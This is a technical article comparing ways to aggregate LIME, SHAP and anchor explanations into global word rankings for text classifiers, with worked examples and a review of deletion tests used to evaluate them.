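TF-IDF reduces the advantage of common words by multiplying a word's count in the document by 1 + ln((N + 1)/(N_j + 1)), where N is the number of documents and N_j is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 1,000 documents, this factor is about 1.1 for a word that appears in 900 of them and about 5.5 for a word that appears in 10. If two such words have equal coefficients and each occurs once in every document that contains it, and the documents are otherwise similar, the common word's column sum is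 about 18 times the rare word's, compared with 90 times without the factor.

Differences in document length can change the order of words with similar scores, but they will rarely explain a large gap. In the example, "funny" leads "awful" by 20 to 18. For a linear classifier, if the reviews containing "funny" had 23% more distinct words, LIME would give "funny" weights about 10% smaller and the lead would vanish, although the classifier had not changed. "Awful" leads "Spielberg" by six to one, and length alone would erase that lead only if the reviews containing "awful" had 36 times as many distinct words. The order of two words with similar scores is therefore weak evidence that the classifier relies more on one than the other.

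The classifier's confidence is a bigger problem. The same change in log-odds can produce a change in probability about fifteen times larger in a borderline review than in a confidently classified one, enough to reverse the order of "awful" and "Spielberg". The SHAP software tutorial *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification* shows how to convert the classifier's probabilities to log-odds, on the grounds that probabilities are not additive. This removes the distortion caused by confidence, but not the effect of length.

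The other assumption is that words that occur more often have a larger effect. This is fair for total effect, provided that the weights are accurate. Van der Linden and colleagues expected it to fail in practice for words such as "the", "and" and "is", which occur often but have low weights. They tested the score on a convolutional neural network, small by current standards, that sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics with about 75% accuracy. They plotted the ten highest-scoring words for each of eight topics. Hockey, baseball and space had their own recognisable groups of words, but several other lists shared the same common words or punctuation marks.

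Many labels make this worse, because when a column mixes weights for different labels, its total grows whether or not the word helps tell the labels apart.

The *text plot* page of SHAP's documentation has a small example with a more modern classifier, a compressed version of BERT. It explains the classifier's predictions for ten film reviews and adds up the absolute weights for each token. The token "a" comes out as very important, partly because it affects the model and partly because it is very common, according to the documentation. Taking each token's largest weight in any review, instead of the sum, produces a different list.

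The way the software handles long texts may add to the score of common words. To save computation, it gives one weight to a whole stretch of text instead of testing every token separately. For a summary, it divides that weight equally among the tokens. In the first of the ten reviews, a stretch of 82 tokens has a weight of 1.306 in log-odds, so each token gets 0.016. Seven of these tokens are "the". The explainer never tested them on their own, but each gets the same credit as "pathetic", which is in the same stretch. Common words occur in nearly every long stretch, so they get such shares throughout the collection.

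Even when the weights are exact, a high total for a very common word can mislead. Suppose "the" adds 0.01 to the probability of "positive" in each of the 900 reviews that contain it. Its total of 9 is correct, but the word raises the probability by the same amount in almost every review, much as slightly lowering the threshold for calling a review positive would. It therefore can't explain why the classifier calls one review positive and another negative. "Awful" can explain such a difference because most reviews don't contain it. People who ask what a classifier relies on usually mean words like "awful", but the column sum doesn't distinguish them from words like "the".

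### The pick step

Ribeiro and colleagues designed the score to choose documents, not to give people a ranking to read. An explanation of a single document shows a word in context, which a list of words cannot do, but nobody will read a thousand explanations. The researchers therefore assumed that a person has the patience for B explanations, and they defined the pick step as choosing which B to show.

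A good selection of documents should have explanations that include the high-scoring words without repeating the same ones. The coverage of a selection is the sum of the scores I_j of all the words that have a nonzero weight in at least one of its explanations, with each word counted once. The task is to find the B documents with the highest coverage.

Finding the best set exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast enough for large collections. The pick step uses a greedy method instead. It starts with the document that has the highest coverage on its own, then repeatedly adds whichever document raises the coverage most. Suppose the six words of the running example are the only ones that matter and there are four reviews to choose from:

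| Review | Words with a nonzero weight | Coverage alone | Gain after choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the, funny, awful | 11.7 | – |
| B | the, funny, Spielberg | 9.2 | 1.7 |
| C | Spielberg, code word | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| D | the, awful, lollies | 8.2 | 0.9 |

The greedy method chooses review A first and review C second. C has the lowest coverage on its own, but both of its words are new, while B and D mostly repeat A's words.

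The square root also affects which reviews are selected. Suppose one review's explanation contains only "funny" and another's contains "the" and "Spielberg". The first review scores higher with plain column sums (20 to 12), but the second scores higher with square roots (4.73 to 4.47). Because several middling words can outscore one strong word when the root is used, the selected reviews show a wider range of words.

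A document's gain can only shrink as the selection grows, because other documents may already have covered its words. This property, called submodularity, guarantees that the greedy method reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. This is because adding all B documents of the best set to the current selection would close the whole gap to the best coverage, and their combined gain can't exceed the sum of their individual gains. At least one of them must therefore close at least 1/B of the gap. The greedy method takes the document with the largest gain, so it closes at least that much at every step. After B steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/B)^B of the best coverage, which is always less than 1/e. With five documents, the method reaches at least 67%.

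The guarantee is about coverage, which is a crude measure. A review covers a word if the word has any nonzero weight in it, so a weight of 0.001 for "funny" counts as much as a weight of 0.40. One review is also enough to cover "funny", so a reader shown only that review will see the word push the prediction in one direction and won't learn that it pushes the other way in half of its reviews.

Keeping every weight in the table is sensible, but it makes the pick step tend to choose the longest reviews. Under the rule about nonzero weights, these reviews cover the most words because they have the most nonzero cells. Dropping all but the largest ten or so weights in each row before the pick step avoids this. The LIME software has such a limit built in. By default, it draws 1,000 documents at random, explains each with at most ten words, and returns five of these explanations. It also saves the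 others, so a user can compute the word ranking from the same run.

### What the 2016 experiments tested

In three experiments, one with simulated people and two with real people, Ribeiro and colleagues compared the pick step with choosing the documents at random.

For the simulation, the researchers added ten artificial words to reviews of books and DVDs. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other, so it carried some information about the label. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of the reviews of both classes and carried none. The researchers then trained pairs of random forests until they had two whose validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other, too close to tell which was better, but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5%.

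The simulated person looked at B explanations from each classifier and distrusted any artificial word in them. It then chose the classifier with fewer predictions that depended on the distrusted words. Over 800 runs, it chose the better classifier most often with LIME and the pick step. The advantage of this combination over random picking was greatest when the person saw only a few explanations.

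These conditions suit a score that favours recurring words. If the two classes were the same size, each artificial word appeared in about 15% of the training reviews, making it more common than "funny" in the running example. The result is good evidence that the pick step helps expose frequent spurious features, but it has little bearing on a feature like the code word.

The second experiment used two versions of the newsgroup classifier for atheism and Christianity, the original and the cleaned version that did better on outside web pages. Workers without machine learning expertise, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw explanations from both versions side by side and judged which would do better in the real world. Each worker saw six documents with six words per explanation, and 100 workers took part in each condition. Workers usually chose the cleaned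 version in every condition, although the original had higher held-out accuracy. They chose it considerably more often when the pick step had selected the documents.

In the third experiment, workers tried to repair the original version. Ten people each saw ten explained documents, with ten words per explanation, and marked the words they thought the classifier should not use. The researchers removed each person's words and retrained, which gave ten new classifiers. Five new people then worked on each of these, and another five on each of the results, which gave 250 classifiers after three rounds. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. The workers never saw the web pages and judged the words only by their meaning, but accuracy on the web pages rose, and it rose more with the pick step than with random picking.

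By the end, the workers had removed an average of 200 words with the pick step and 157 with random picking. They largely agreed on the 200 words, with at least half of the workers choosing 174 of them and all of the workers choosing 68. The difference between the two averages probably comes from repetition. Ten explanations of ten words each can show at most 100 different words per round, or 300 over three rounds, and randomly picked documents fill some of those places with words the worker has already seen.

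If that is right, much of the benefit came from avoiding repetition, and the square-root-sum score may have contributed little. All three experiments tested the choice of documents. None tested whether the highest-scoring words were the ones the classifier relied on most, and van der Linden and colleagues criticised the paper for not evaluating the score itself. A more direct test would keep the greedy selection but replace the scores, for instance by giving every word a score of 1. The selection would still avoid showing the same words twice, and it might have helped the workers just as much.

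## Other ways to score a column

The square-root-sum score seems to misrank two of the six words in the running example. It ranks "the" third, although the classifier may ignore it, and the code word fifth, although that word decides the prediction wherever it occurs. Other formulas correct one fault or the other. Most use the same explanation table, so anyone who has stored the signed weights can compute several scores in seconds and compare them.

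### Dividing by the number of documents

To stop common words from ranking too high, van der Linden and colleagues proposed the average score:

average_j = ( |W_1j| + … + |W_nj| ) / (number of documents where W_ij is not zero)

"The" drops to last place, and the full order is "lollies" (0.90), the code word (0.80), "awful" (0.30), "funny" (0.20), "Spielberg" (0.15) and "the" (0.01).

The problem is now at the top of the list, where the code word belongs but "lollies" appears only because of one bad explanation. The average score doesn't distinguish the two cases because it doesn't reflect how many weights were averaged. Many words in any collection occur only once or twice, so in practice the list fills up with rare words that happened to get large weights.

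As a quick fix, Mor and colleagues tested the average score with a minimum of five occurrences in the training set. If the training set in the example has similar counts, this leaves only "awful", "funny", "Spielberg" and "the", so it removes the code word too. A minimum of two would separate the code word from "lollies" here, but only by luck, because many words with bad weights occur twice. Explaining the same review again with new random copies is a better check, because sampling noise changes from run to run.

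The formula counts only nonzero weights, so limiting each explanation to K words can inflate a word's average. Mor and colleagues instead divide by all of the word's occurrences. For anchors, their score is the share of a word's occurrences in which it is an anchor. A word that occurs only once, as an anchor, gets the maximum score of 1.

Van der Linden and colleagues also point out that the average score is based on the assumption that a word has a similar effect wherever it occurs. This is false for words tied to one class. Suppose a classifier sorts posts into 20 topics, and "ice" has a weight of 0.50 in 20 posts about hockey and 0.01 in 180 posts about other things. Its average is 0.059, so a word with a weight of 0.10 everywhere would rank above it, although "ice" is five times as strong in the hockey posts.

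### Penalising rare words

A gentler alternative to a minimum count is to lower a word's score gradually as it gets rarer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, did this as the first step of a search for spurious features in BERT classifiers. They had noticed that some words with very few occurrences got very high scores by accident. Their formula is

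score_j = log(importance_j) − λ / log(1 + c_j)

where c_j is the number of times word j occurs and λ is a number that the user chooses. The importance is the word's average weight divided by the sum of all the words' averages. That division lowers every logarithm by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

The penalty is equivalent to multiplying a word's average by exp(−λ/log(1 + c_j)). With natural logarithms and λ = 1, this factor is 0.24 for a word that occurs once, 0.40 for a word that occurs twice, 0.72 for 20 occurrences and 0.86 for 900. It sharply reduces the averages of the rarest words but hardly distinguishes between common and very common ones.

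Applied to the average absolute weights of the running example, with one occurrence per review, the formula gives these rankings:

| λ | Order of the six words |
|---|---|
| 0 | lollies, code word, awful, funny, Spielberg, the |
| 1 | code word, awful, lollies, funny, Spielberg, the |
| 3 | awful, funny, Spielberg, code word, lollies, the |
| 10 | awful, funny, Spielberg, the, code word, lollies |

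The code word ranks first for any λ between about 0.22 and 1.47. It falls behind "Spielberg" at about 2.9 and behind "the" at about 5.7. The explanation table gives no reason to prefer one of these values over another. Setting λ to 1 looks right here only because we are told in advance that the code word is real and the weight of "lollies" is noise. An auditor who suspects tampering would probably pick a low value, someone worried about noise would pick a high one, and each would get a list that fits their expectations. Choosing λ therefore means deciding how far to distrust rare words, so a report of such a ranking should state λ. It should also state the base of the logarithm, since the same λ acts about 5.3 times as strongly with base 10.

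Wang and colleagues compared the top 50 words at λ = 4, 6, 8 and 10. The lists for 8 and 10 shared 92% of their words, but the lists for 4 and 10 shared only 56%. They concluded that the method is not very sensitive to λ, which seems too favorable given that 22 of the 50 words changed between 4 and 10. All four values also heavily penalize rare words. A word that occurs twice keeps less than 3% of its average at λ = 4 and about 0.01% at λ = 10.

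The formula in the paper's text divides every word's total by the same number, which amounts to a column sum, while the pseudocode divides each total by the number of times that word occurs. Only the pseudocode version has the problem that the penalty is meant to solve. Before averaging, the method also gives each weight a plus sign if the classifier called the text positive and a minus sign if it called the text negative. A word that occurs mostly in negative reviews then has a negative average, and if the sum of all the averages is positive, the word's importance has no logarithm. This may be why the top words that Wang and colleagues list for film reviews, such as "terrific", "impeccable" and "exhilarating", are all praise. Averaging absolute weights, as in the table above, avoids this problem.

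### Changing the weights before adding them

Some published scores look like the square-root-sum score but behave quite differently, because they take a root or a square of each weight before adding. *NormLime* (Ahern, Noack and colleagues, 2019) describes LIME's own score as the square root of the sum of the squared weights, but the formula Ribeiro and colleagues gave for text adds the absolute weights without squaring them.

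The table below compares the totals, assuming that each word has the same absolute weight in every review that contains it.

| Word | Sum of square roots | Sum of weights | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| funny | 44.7 | 20 | 4.00 |
| awful | 32.9 | 18 | 5.40 |
| the | 90.0 | 9 | 0.09 |
| Spielberg | 7.7 | 3 | 0.45 |
| (code word) | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.28 |
| lollies | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

Squaring gives strength more influence and frequency less. "Awful" and "funny" still rank highest, but the code word rises to third place and "the" drops to last. This is arguably the best of the three rankings for someone who wants common and rare features on one list. However, "lollies" also rises, to fourth place, because squaring makes the score more sensitive to a single large error.

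Taking roots first does the opposite and puts "the" far ahead of everything else. Morales-Sánchez, Montalvo and Martínez (2026) use a score of this kind in *Reliable Automated Triage in Spanish Clinical Notes*, where they trained a relative of BERT to flag patients whose notes suggest a possible HIV infection. They take the square root of each word's weight in each patient's notes, so that a few extreme documents don't dominate, and then average over patients. They offset the root with a factor based on inverse document frequency. The textbook form of that factor is the logarithm of the number of documents divided by the number that contain the word, and using it in the running example gives the order "funny", "awful", "Spielberg", the code word, "the" and "lollies". They describe their factor as a modified version that favours words with consistent importance, so it may behave differently.

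Their weights come from attention and have no sign. To find a word's direction, they mask the word throughout a patient's notes and see which way the classifier's output moves. This takes little computation and can add signs to any table that lacks them.

*NormLime* proposes a different change, meant to make weights from different explanations easier to compare. It multiplies each absolute weight by that word's share of its own explanation, then averages over the explanations that use the word:

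score_j = average of |W_ij| × ( |W_ij| / sum of the absolute weights in row i )

A word scores highly if it dominates the explanations it appears in. The change does not fully remove differences in scale, since doubling every weight in a row still doubles that row's contribution. It also worsens the average score's weakness. If all the rows had the same total, "lollies" would score nine times as high as "awful", compared with three times as high under the average score.

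Ahern and colleagues had 83 people judge which of four methods best highlighted the pixels that distinguish one handwritten digit from the others. NormLIME got 939 of the 1,660 votes, and their version of the LIME score came second with 438. This is encouraging for images, but every image in that collection has the same grid of pixels, so the experiment has little bearing on nearly empty columns, which are the majority in text.

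### Keeping the signs

All the scores so far, apart from Wang and colleagues' original version, discard the direction of the weights. Averaging the signed weights keeps the direction but gives a balanced word like "funny" a score of zero. If "funny" instead pushed towards "positive" in 60 of its reviews and towards "negative" in 40, its signed weights would add up to 4, the same total as for a word with a weight of +0.10 in 40 reviews. The signed total can't distinguish a strong word with mixed effects from a weaker word with a consistent effect.

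*Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* ranks features once by signed mean and once by absolute mean, cuts each list where the scores level off, and keeps only the features that remain on both. This would discard "funny" if its positive and negative scores cancelled out. That may be acceptable when the aim is to shrink the data for a second classifier, as it was in that paper, but not when the aim is to measure reliance.

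Splitting the weights by sign before adding them works better. *Class Explanations* (Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2023) did this for a Swedish version of BERT that judged whether a speech in the Swedish parliament came from a Social Democrat or a Moderate. The classifier was right about 78% of the time, while two people who tried the task on 100 speeches scored 58% and 56%. The researchers explained 2,000 speeches with LIME, kept ten words per explanation, and made one list of words with weights towards the Moderates and another for the Social Democrats. A word whose weight favours different parties in different speeches appears on both lists.

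The method ranks the words on each list by the sum of their signed weights divided by their number of occurrences. As printed, the formula adds up the whole column, so a word whose positive and negative weights cancel out would still get zero. Adding only the weights whose sign matches the list fixes this. In the running example, if "Spielberg" always pushes towards "positive" and "awful" always towards "negative", the positive list starts with "Spielberg" (0.15) and "funny" (0.10), and the negative list with "awful" (0.30) and "funny" (0.10). The code word and "lollies" are on neither list, because the method drops words that occur in two or fewer documents. In the Swedish data, this rule removed 29% of the words on the Moderate list and 36% of those on the Social Democrat list.

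The resulting lists are easy to read. In translation, the Moderate list starts with "left-wing government", "poverty alleviation" and "benefits dependency", and ends with words such as "as" and "one". When Saynova and colleagues ran LIME's pick step on the same classifier, the explanation for the first speech it chose consisted largely of words such as "is", "the", "we" and "to".

They prefer the political words because people can interpret them, but the common words may matter to the classifier too. A much simpler classifier that only counted words was almost as accurate, at 77%, and "also" was among the words that helped it predict the party. A score that ranks common words lower therefore makes a list more readable, but not necessarily more accurate. Saynova and colleagues' second way of ordering the lists favors readability even more. It sorts the words by a property of their embeddings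 that tends to separate political terms from general ones, and ignores the size of the LIME weights, so a word's place on that list doesn't show how much the classifier relies on it.

*EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) also splits words by sign. Its classifier, built on the small language model DistilGPT2, judges whether the customer in a hotel or travel dialogue is a person or a chatbot. The method counts how often each word or phrase has a weight towards "AI" and how often towards "human", ignoring the size of the weights. One of its scores is a log-odds ratio, which compares how common the word is in the two groups. In the running example, "funny" and "the" would both score about zero if the two groups were of similar size.

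They also computed a separate ranking for each dialogue act (what the speaker is doing, such as stating the number of travellers). These rankings matched individual predictions better than a single global ranking in every setting they tested. When customers state their travel needs, for example, "any recommendations?" is a sign of a chatbot and "my wife" a sign of a person. Splitting a column by context relaxes the assumption that a word has the same effect everywhere. A film-review table could have one column for "funny" in reviews of comedies and another for "funny" in reviews of horror films. Each column would contain fewer weights, so its score would be noisier.

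### Scores for each predicted class

When there are many classes, a word can matter a lot for one and hardly at all for the rest. Van der Linden and colleagues therefore also compute each score for one class at a time, using only the documents that the classifier assigned to that class. In the example with 20 topics, "ice" averages 0.50 for hockey, compared with 0.059 overall.

This method groups weights by predicted class rather than by sign, so a word's weight can count towards the wrong class. If the classifier classifies a review as positive despite the word "awful", the absolute weight of "awful" in that review is added to the word's score for the positive class. Splitting the weights by sign avoids this.

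Van der Linden and colleagues also wanted a single ranking that favours words tied to one class. They start with a word's square-root-sum score for each class and divide it by the sum of its scores for all classes. This gives shares p_cj that add up to 1. They then compute the entropy of the shares,

H_j = − Σ_c p_cj log(p_cj)

which is zero if one class has the whole score and highest if the classes share it equally. The final score is

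score_j = ( 1 − (H_j − H_min) / (H_max − H_min) ) × square-root-sum score

where H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest entropies of any word. A word that occurs only once always has an entropy of zero, so the factor alone would put all such words at the top. Multiplying by the square-root-sum score prevents this.

In the running example, suppose that "funny" and "the" have equal total weight in reviews predicted positive and reviews predicted negative, and that each of the other words occurs in only one of these groups. "Funny" and "the" then get zero. The others keep their square-root-sum scores, so the order is "awful" (4.24), "Spielberg" (1.73), the code word (1.26) and "lollies" (0.95). This corrects the high rank of "the", but it treats "funny", which strongly affects 100 predictions, as if it had no effect. The same could happen to "not" in a sentiment classifier.

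When there are only two classes, a few predictions can also change the score a lot. Suppose the classifier classifies 6 of the 60 reviews containing "awful" as positive. The weights of "awful" then sum to 16.2 in the negative group and 1.8 in the positive group. Taking square roots gives shares of 0.75 and 0.25, which reduces the factor to 0.19 and the score of "awful" from 4.24 to 0.80, below that of "lollies". Computing the shares from the plain sums would give a score of 2.25, so it seems better to leave out the roots at that step.

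The entropy-based score works better with 20 classes, because a word can occur in several topics and still be far from the maximum entropy. In van der Linden and colleagues' newsgroup test, it gave a recognisable group of words for all eight topics, compared with three for the square-root-sum score. The entropy-based score makes little difference when anchors are the explainer. Mor and colleagues found that a word is usually an anchor for at most one class, so most words already have low entropy.

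### A probability model for anchors

An explainer that marks words as anchors will sometimes mark "the" by accident. Mor and colleagues designed a score that estimates how much of a word's anchor count comes from such accidents.

One scoring method treats each word in a document as a random draw. A word not marked as an anchor comes from p, a distribution of ordinary words. With probability α, a word marked as an anchor comes from q, a distribution of true anchor words. Otherwise, the mark is a mistake and the word comes from p. A word's score is its probability under q.

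To estimate q for one predicted class, let A⁺(w) be the number of times word w is an anchor and A⁻(w) the number of times it occurs without being one. The logarithm of the probability of all the documents is

Σ_w [ A⁺(w) log( αq(w) + (1 − α)p(w) ) + A⁻(w) log p(w) ]

Mor and colleagues maximise this with Lagrange multipliers, but there is a shorter route. Write r(w) for αq(w) + (1 − α)p(w), which is the probability that a marked word is w. The first part of the sum now depends only on r and the second only on p. Each part is largest when the probabilities equal the observed shares. So r(w) is the word's share of all anchors, p(w) is its share of all non-anchors, and solving for q gives

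q(w) = (1/α) × (share of anchors) − (1/α − 1) × (share of non-anchors)

The score can be negative for a word that is much more common among non-anchors. Mor and colleagues then add the same constant to every word's score and rescale, which leaves the order unchanged.

The table shows an invented example. In the reviews that the classifier labeled negative, the explainer marked 500 words as anchors and left 10,000 unmarked. "Spielberg" is missing because it occurs only in positive reviews. The last column uses α = 0.5, as Mor and colleagues did.

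| Word | Anchor | Not anchor | Share of anchors | Share of non-anchors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 45 | 15 | 0.090 | 0.0015 | 0.179 |
| funny | 12 | 38 | 0.024 | 0.0038 | 0.044 |
| the | 14 | 436 | 0.028 | 0.0436 | 0.012 |
| (code word) | 2 | 0 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.008 |
| lollies | 1 | 0 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.004 |

The square-root-sum score ranks words by anchor count, so it would put "the" (14 anchors) above "funny" (12). The probabilistic score puts "funny" well ahead. It ranks the code word and "lollies" last, because a word that is an anchor only once or twice has a tiny share of all anchors, whereas the average score would give both words the maximum of 1. The probabilistic score therefore corrects the bias towards common words without promoting rare ones, but it does not help find the code word.

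α matters in the same way as λ does in the frequency penalty. At α = 1 the subtraction disappears and the ranking is the same as ranking by count. At α = 0.4 "the" falls below "lollies". The documents don't determine α, because their probability depends only on r and p, and different values of α can give the same r with a different q.

Mor and colleagues compared the top ten words under three scores for DeBERTa classifiers that detect spam among product reviews:

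| Score | Toy reviews, classified as genuine | Home and kitchen reviews, classified as spam |
|---|---|---|
| Square-root-sum | not, but, it, the, disappointment, to, this, broke, was, small | great, love, best, good, and, my, I, perfect, loves, ever |
| Average | narrower, tipping, expanding, mouths, stains, tone, files, obscure, faint, health | castle, boys, visited, wars, kumar, vibrant, lavender, implement, farewell, silky |
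| Probabilistic | not, but, disappointment, broke, small, it, would, waste, only, price | great, love, best, excellent, perfect, loves, wonderful, happy, pleased, good |

The square-root-sum and probabilistic lists share six of their ten words for both classifiers. For the toy reviews, the probabilistic list has "would", "waste", "only" and "price" in place of "the", "to", "this" and "was". For the home reviews, it has four words of praise in place of "and", "my", "I" and "ever". The average score's lists share no words with the others and look like a random sample of rare words.

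The change can be much larger for words that are common because of the subject of the texts. In a collection of tweets about the coronavirus, "corona" ranked about 15th among the words for positive sentiment under the square-root-sum score and about 750th under the probabilistic score.

Mor and colleagues consider the probabilistic lists more useful, although the deletion test rated them about the same as the square-root-sum lists. The probabilistic lists look more sensible, but an accurate score would also produce a strange list if the classifier had learned something strange. For example, "Kumar" may be noise or the name of a prolific spammer, and readers can't tell which from the list alone.

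### The mean absolute Shapley value

Outside text, the most familiar global score is probably the mean absolute Shapley value. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) defines it as the average of a feature's absolute Shapley value over the whole data distribution. If words missing from a document always have a value of zero, this average is the column sum divided by the number of documents, and it ranks words exactly as the square-root-sum score does.

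But their version of SHAP compares each case with others drawn at random from the data, so a missing word can also have a value. The absence of "awful", for example, counts slightly in a review's favour. Suppose a word occurs in a share s of the documents and adds w to the output whenever it is present, regardless of the other words. Its Shapley value is w(1 − s) where it is present and −ws where it is absent, so its mean absolute value is 2|w|s(1 − s). This is 0.034 for "awful" and 0.0018 for "the", a ratio of 19 to 1, compared with 2 to 1 in the column sums. A word that is present almost everywhere gets little credit because most of the comparison cases contain it too. The code word gets 0.0032, so it also moves ahead of "the".

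People often use this score to decide which features to ignore, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that even a score of exactly zero does not justify ignoring a feature. In their counterexample, the data has two features and all the points lie on a ring. The function depends on the first feature, yet that feature's Shapley value is zero at every point on the ring. This happens because SHAP combines the first feature of one point with the second feature of another, which produces points off the ring. The function's values at those points can be chosen to cancel out its real dependence on the first feature.

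Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the explanations, so that the explained cases include these unusual combinations. They proved that a small score then means that removing the feature has little effect. The result also holds for KernelSHAP, however poorly it approximates the true Shapley values. The remedy is hard to apply to text, because shuffling the columns would give each document a random set of words with no order, and someone would have to decide how to turn that set into a text that can be used as input for the classifier. Until someone solves this, a low score for a word is weak evidence that the classifier does not rely on it.

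### Choosing a score

The last column of this table gives the three highest-ranked words in the running example, under the assumptions stated for each score.

| Score | Question it answers | Top three |
|---|---|---|
| Square-root-sum | Which words moved the predictions most in total? | funny, awful, the |
| Average | Which words move a prediction most when they are present? | lollies, code word, awful |
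| Average with a minimum count of five | The same, leaving out words with too few weights to average | awful, funny, Spielberg |
| Frequency penalty | The same, with a chosen amount of distrust for rare words | depends on λ |
| Sum of squares | Which words had the most effect in total, if large shifts matter more than many small ones? | awful, funny, code word |
| NormLIME | Which words dominate the explanations they appear in? | lollies, code word, awful |
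| Signed mean over all documents | Which words favour one label overall? | awful, Spielberg, code word |
| Separate lists by sign | Which words push towards this label? | awful, funny, the (for "negative") |
| Entropy-weighted | Which words have their effect in only one predicted class? | awful, Spielberg, code word |
| Probabilistic anchor score | Which words are anchors more often than their frequency alone would explain? | awful, funny, the (for "negative") |
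| Mean absolute Shapley value, relative to random documents | How much does the presence or absence of the word move a typical prediction? | awful, Spielberg, code word (leaving out "funny", whose effect varies) |

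## Testing whether the ranking matches the classifier

Each score produces a different ranking from the same explanation weights, and the weights alone can't show which ranking is right. The classifier accepts any text, so editing documents and running it on them can help test a ranking. If a word matters as much as its rank suggests, adding or removing it should change the output accordingly.

### Deleting the top words

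The most common check is the deletion test, which removes the top-ranked words and measures how far the predicted probability falls. It has two versions, which remove different words.

In the version by van der Linden and colleagues, every document loses its own K highest-ranked words. The global ranking decides the order, but different documents lose different words. The score is

score(K) = 1/(K + 1) × average over documents of Σ_{k=0…K} [ f(x) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ]

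where x is a document, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the same document without its k highest-ranked words, and f is the probability of the label that the classifier originally predicted.

Mor and colleagues instead take the top k words of the whole ranking and remove that fixed list from every document. A document that contains none of the words stays as it was. They test one predicted label c at a time:

score(k) = 1/(k + 1) × average over documents classified as c of Σ_{i=1…k} [ f_c(d) − f_c(d⁽ⁱ⁾) ]

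Here d⁽ⁱ⁾ is document d with every occurrence of the first i words on the list removed, and f_c is the probability of label c. Both formulas add up the fall in probability after each removal, so a strong word raises the score more if it comes early.

The two versions can disagree about the same rankings. In the running example of 1,000 film reviews, suppose that "the" and "lollies" have no real effect, that the other weights are correct, and that every word supports the predicted label wherever it occurs. Suppose also that no review contains two of the five rarer words, and that every review with "Spielberg" or the code word also contains "the". Testing both labels together gives these scores:

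| Test | Square-root-sum ranking | Average ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of the top three words | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| Each review's highest-ranked word | 0.019 | 0.021 |

With the fixed list, the average ranking gives its first two places to "lollies" and the code word, which together occur in only three reviews. With one word removed per review, those two places do almost no harm. The square-root-sum ranking now does slightly worse, because it removes "the" from the 22 reviews where "Spielberg" or the code word had the real effect.

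### Two studies that disagree

Van der Linden and colleagues ran the per-document test on two small networks. One was an LSTM that judged sentiment with 85% accuracy, using a collection of 3,000 sentences from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. The other was the convolutional network that sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics. They removed up to 20 words per sentence and up to 50 per post, and compared removing words in each ranking's order with removing them at random.

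The square-root-sum score did only slightly better than random removal on both tasks. Its curve started no more steeply than the curve for random removal, so the first words it removed mattered no more than randomly chosen words. The average score and the entropy-based score both did clearly better, with the average score slightly ahead on the sentences and the entropy-based score ahead on the newsgroup posts.

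Mor and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with fixed lists of up to 20 words. They had DeBERTa classify two datasets of tweets by sentiment and two datasets of product reviews as spam or genuine. The average score did worst, while the square-root-sum and entropy-based scores came close to the probabilistic score. BERT and logistic regression gave the same pattern, so the choice of classifier probably doesn't explain the conflict with the 2019 study.

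The most likely explanation is the difference between the two tests. This is an inference, since neither paper ran both tests on the same rankings. Deleting a fixed list of rare words changes few documents. If each of 20 words occurs in 5 of 5,000 documents, the deletions change at most 100 documents, and the average fall in probability can't exceed 0.02 even if the probability drops from 1 to 0 in all of them. The per-document test removes words from every document. A ranking led by common words does badly on it because words like "the" and "it" are removed while the words that decide the prediction remain.

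Two results fit this explanation. In the 2024 study, the average score did worse than all the others, including its own variant that required at least five occurrences. Yuan and colleagues also used the fixed-list test on their chatbot detector, and got lower scores for texts that the detector classified as human. They attribute this to people's more varied language, which means that any one text contains fewer of the top 20 words.

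The studies differed in other ways that may also have contributed:

- The 2019 study used LIME, which can give "the" a small weight in almost every document. The 2024 study used anchors, which give most common words a zero in most documents, so the square-root-sum score had less noise to add up.
- Mor and colleagues made a separate ranking for each predicted label. Van der Linden and colleagues tested one ranking for all labels.
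- Mor and colleagues used only texts of up to 200 characters, while the newsgroup posts were much longer.
- The 2019 average divides by the number of nonzero weights, and the 2024 average divides by all of the word's occurrences.

Running both tests on the same rankings would show how much each difference matters.

I don't expect either test to find the best score for every purpose, because each assumes how much frequency should count. If the weights were exact and the effects of words simply added up, ranking words by total effect would always do best on the fixed-list test. If each word also had the same effect wherever it occurred, ranking words by that effect would always do best on the per-document test. The square-root-sum score is meant to measure roughly the first quantity, and the average score the second.

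The same problem affects tests of single explanations. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved that any two of three common tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that choosing a test is not a neutral measurement decision and needs to be justified by the setting.

The fixed-list test is more relevant for a list that people will read, because it tests the words on that list. The per-document test hardly checks those words if they are rare. In the example, the average ranking scored best on the per-document test with "lollies" in first place.

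### How to read a deletion score

Most of the global scores use absolute weights, but the deletion test subtracts rises in probability from falls. A word like "funny", which raises the probability in some texts and lowers it in others, can therefore score zero on the test. Averaging the absolute change would match the definition of reliance better.

A deletion score also means little unless we know the range of scores possible for that classifier. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two linear models of four features. The first has coefficients of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. If all four features are present and a test removes them in the correct order, from largest coefficient to smallest, the first model's output falls by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 after successive removals, an average of 0.75. The second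 model's average is 0.90. Both rankings are perfect, but the second model scores higher because it depends mostly on one feature.

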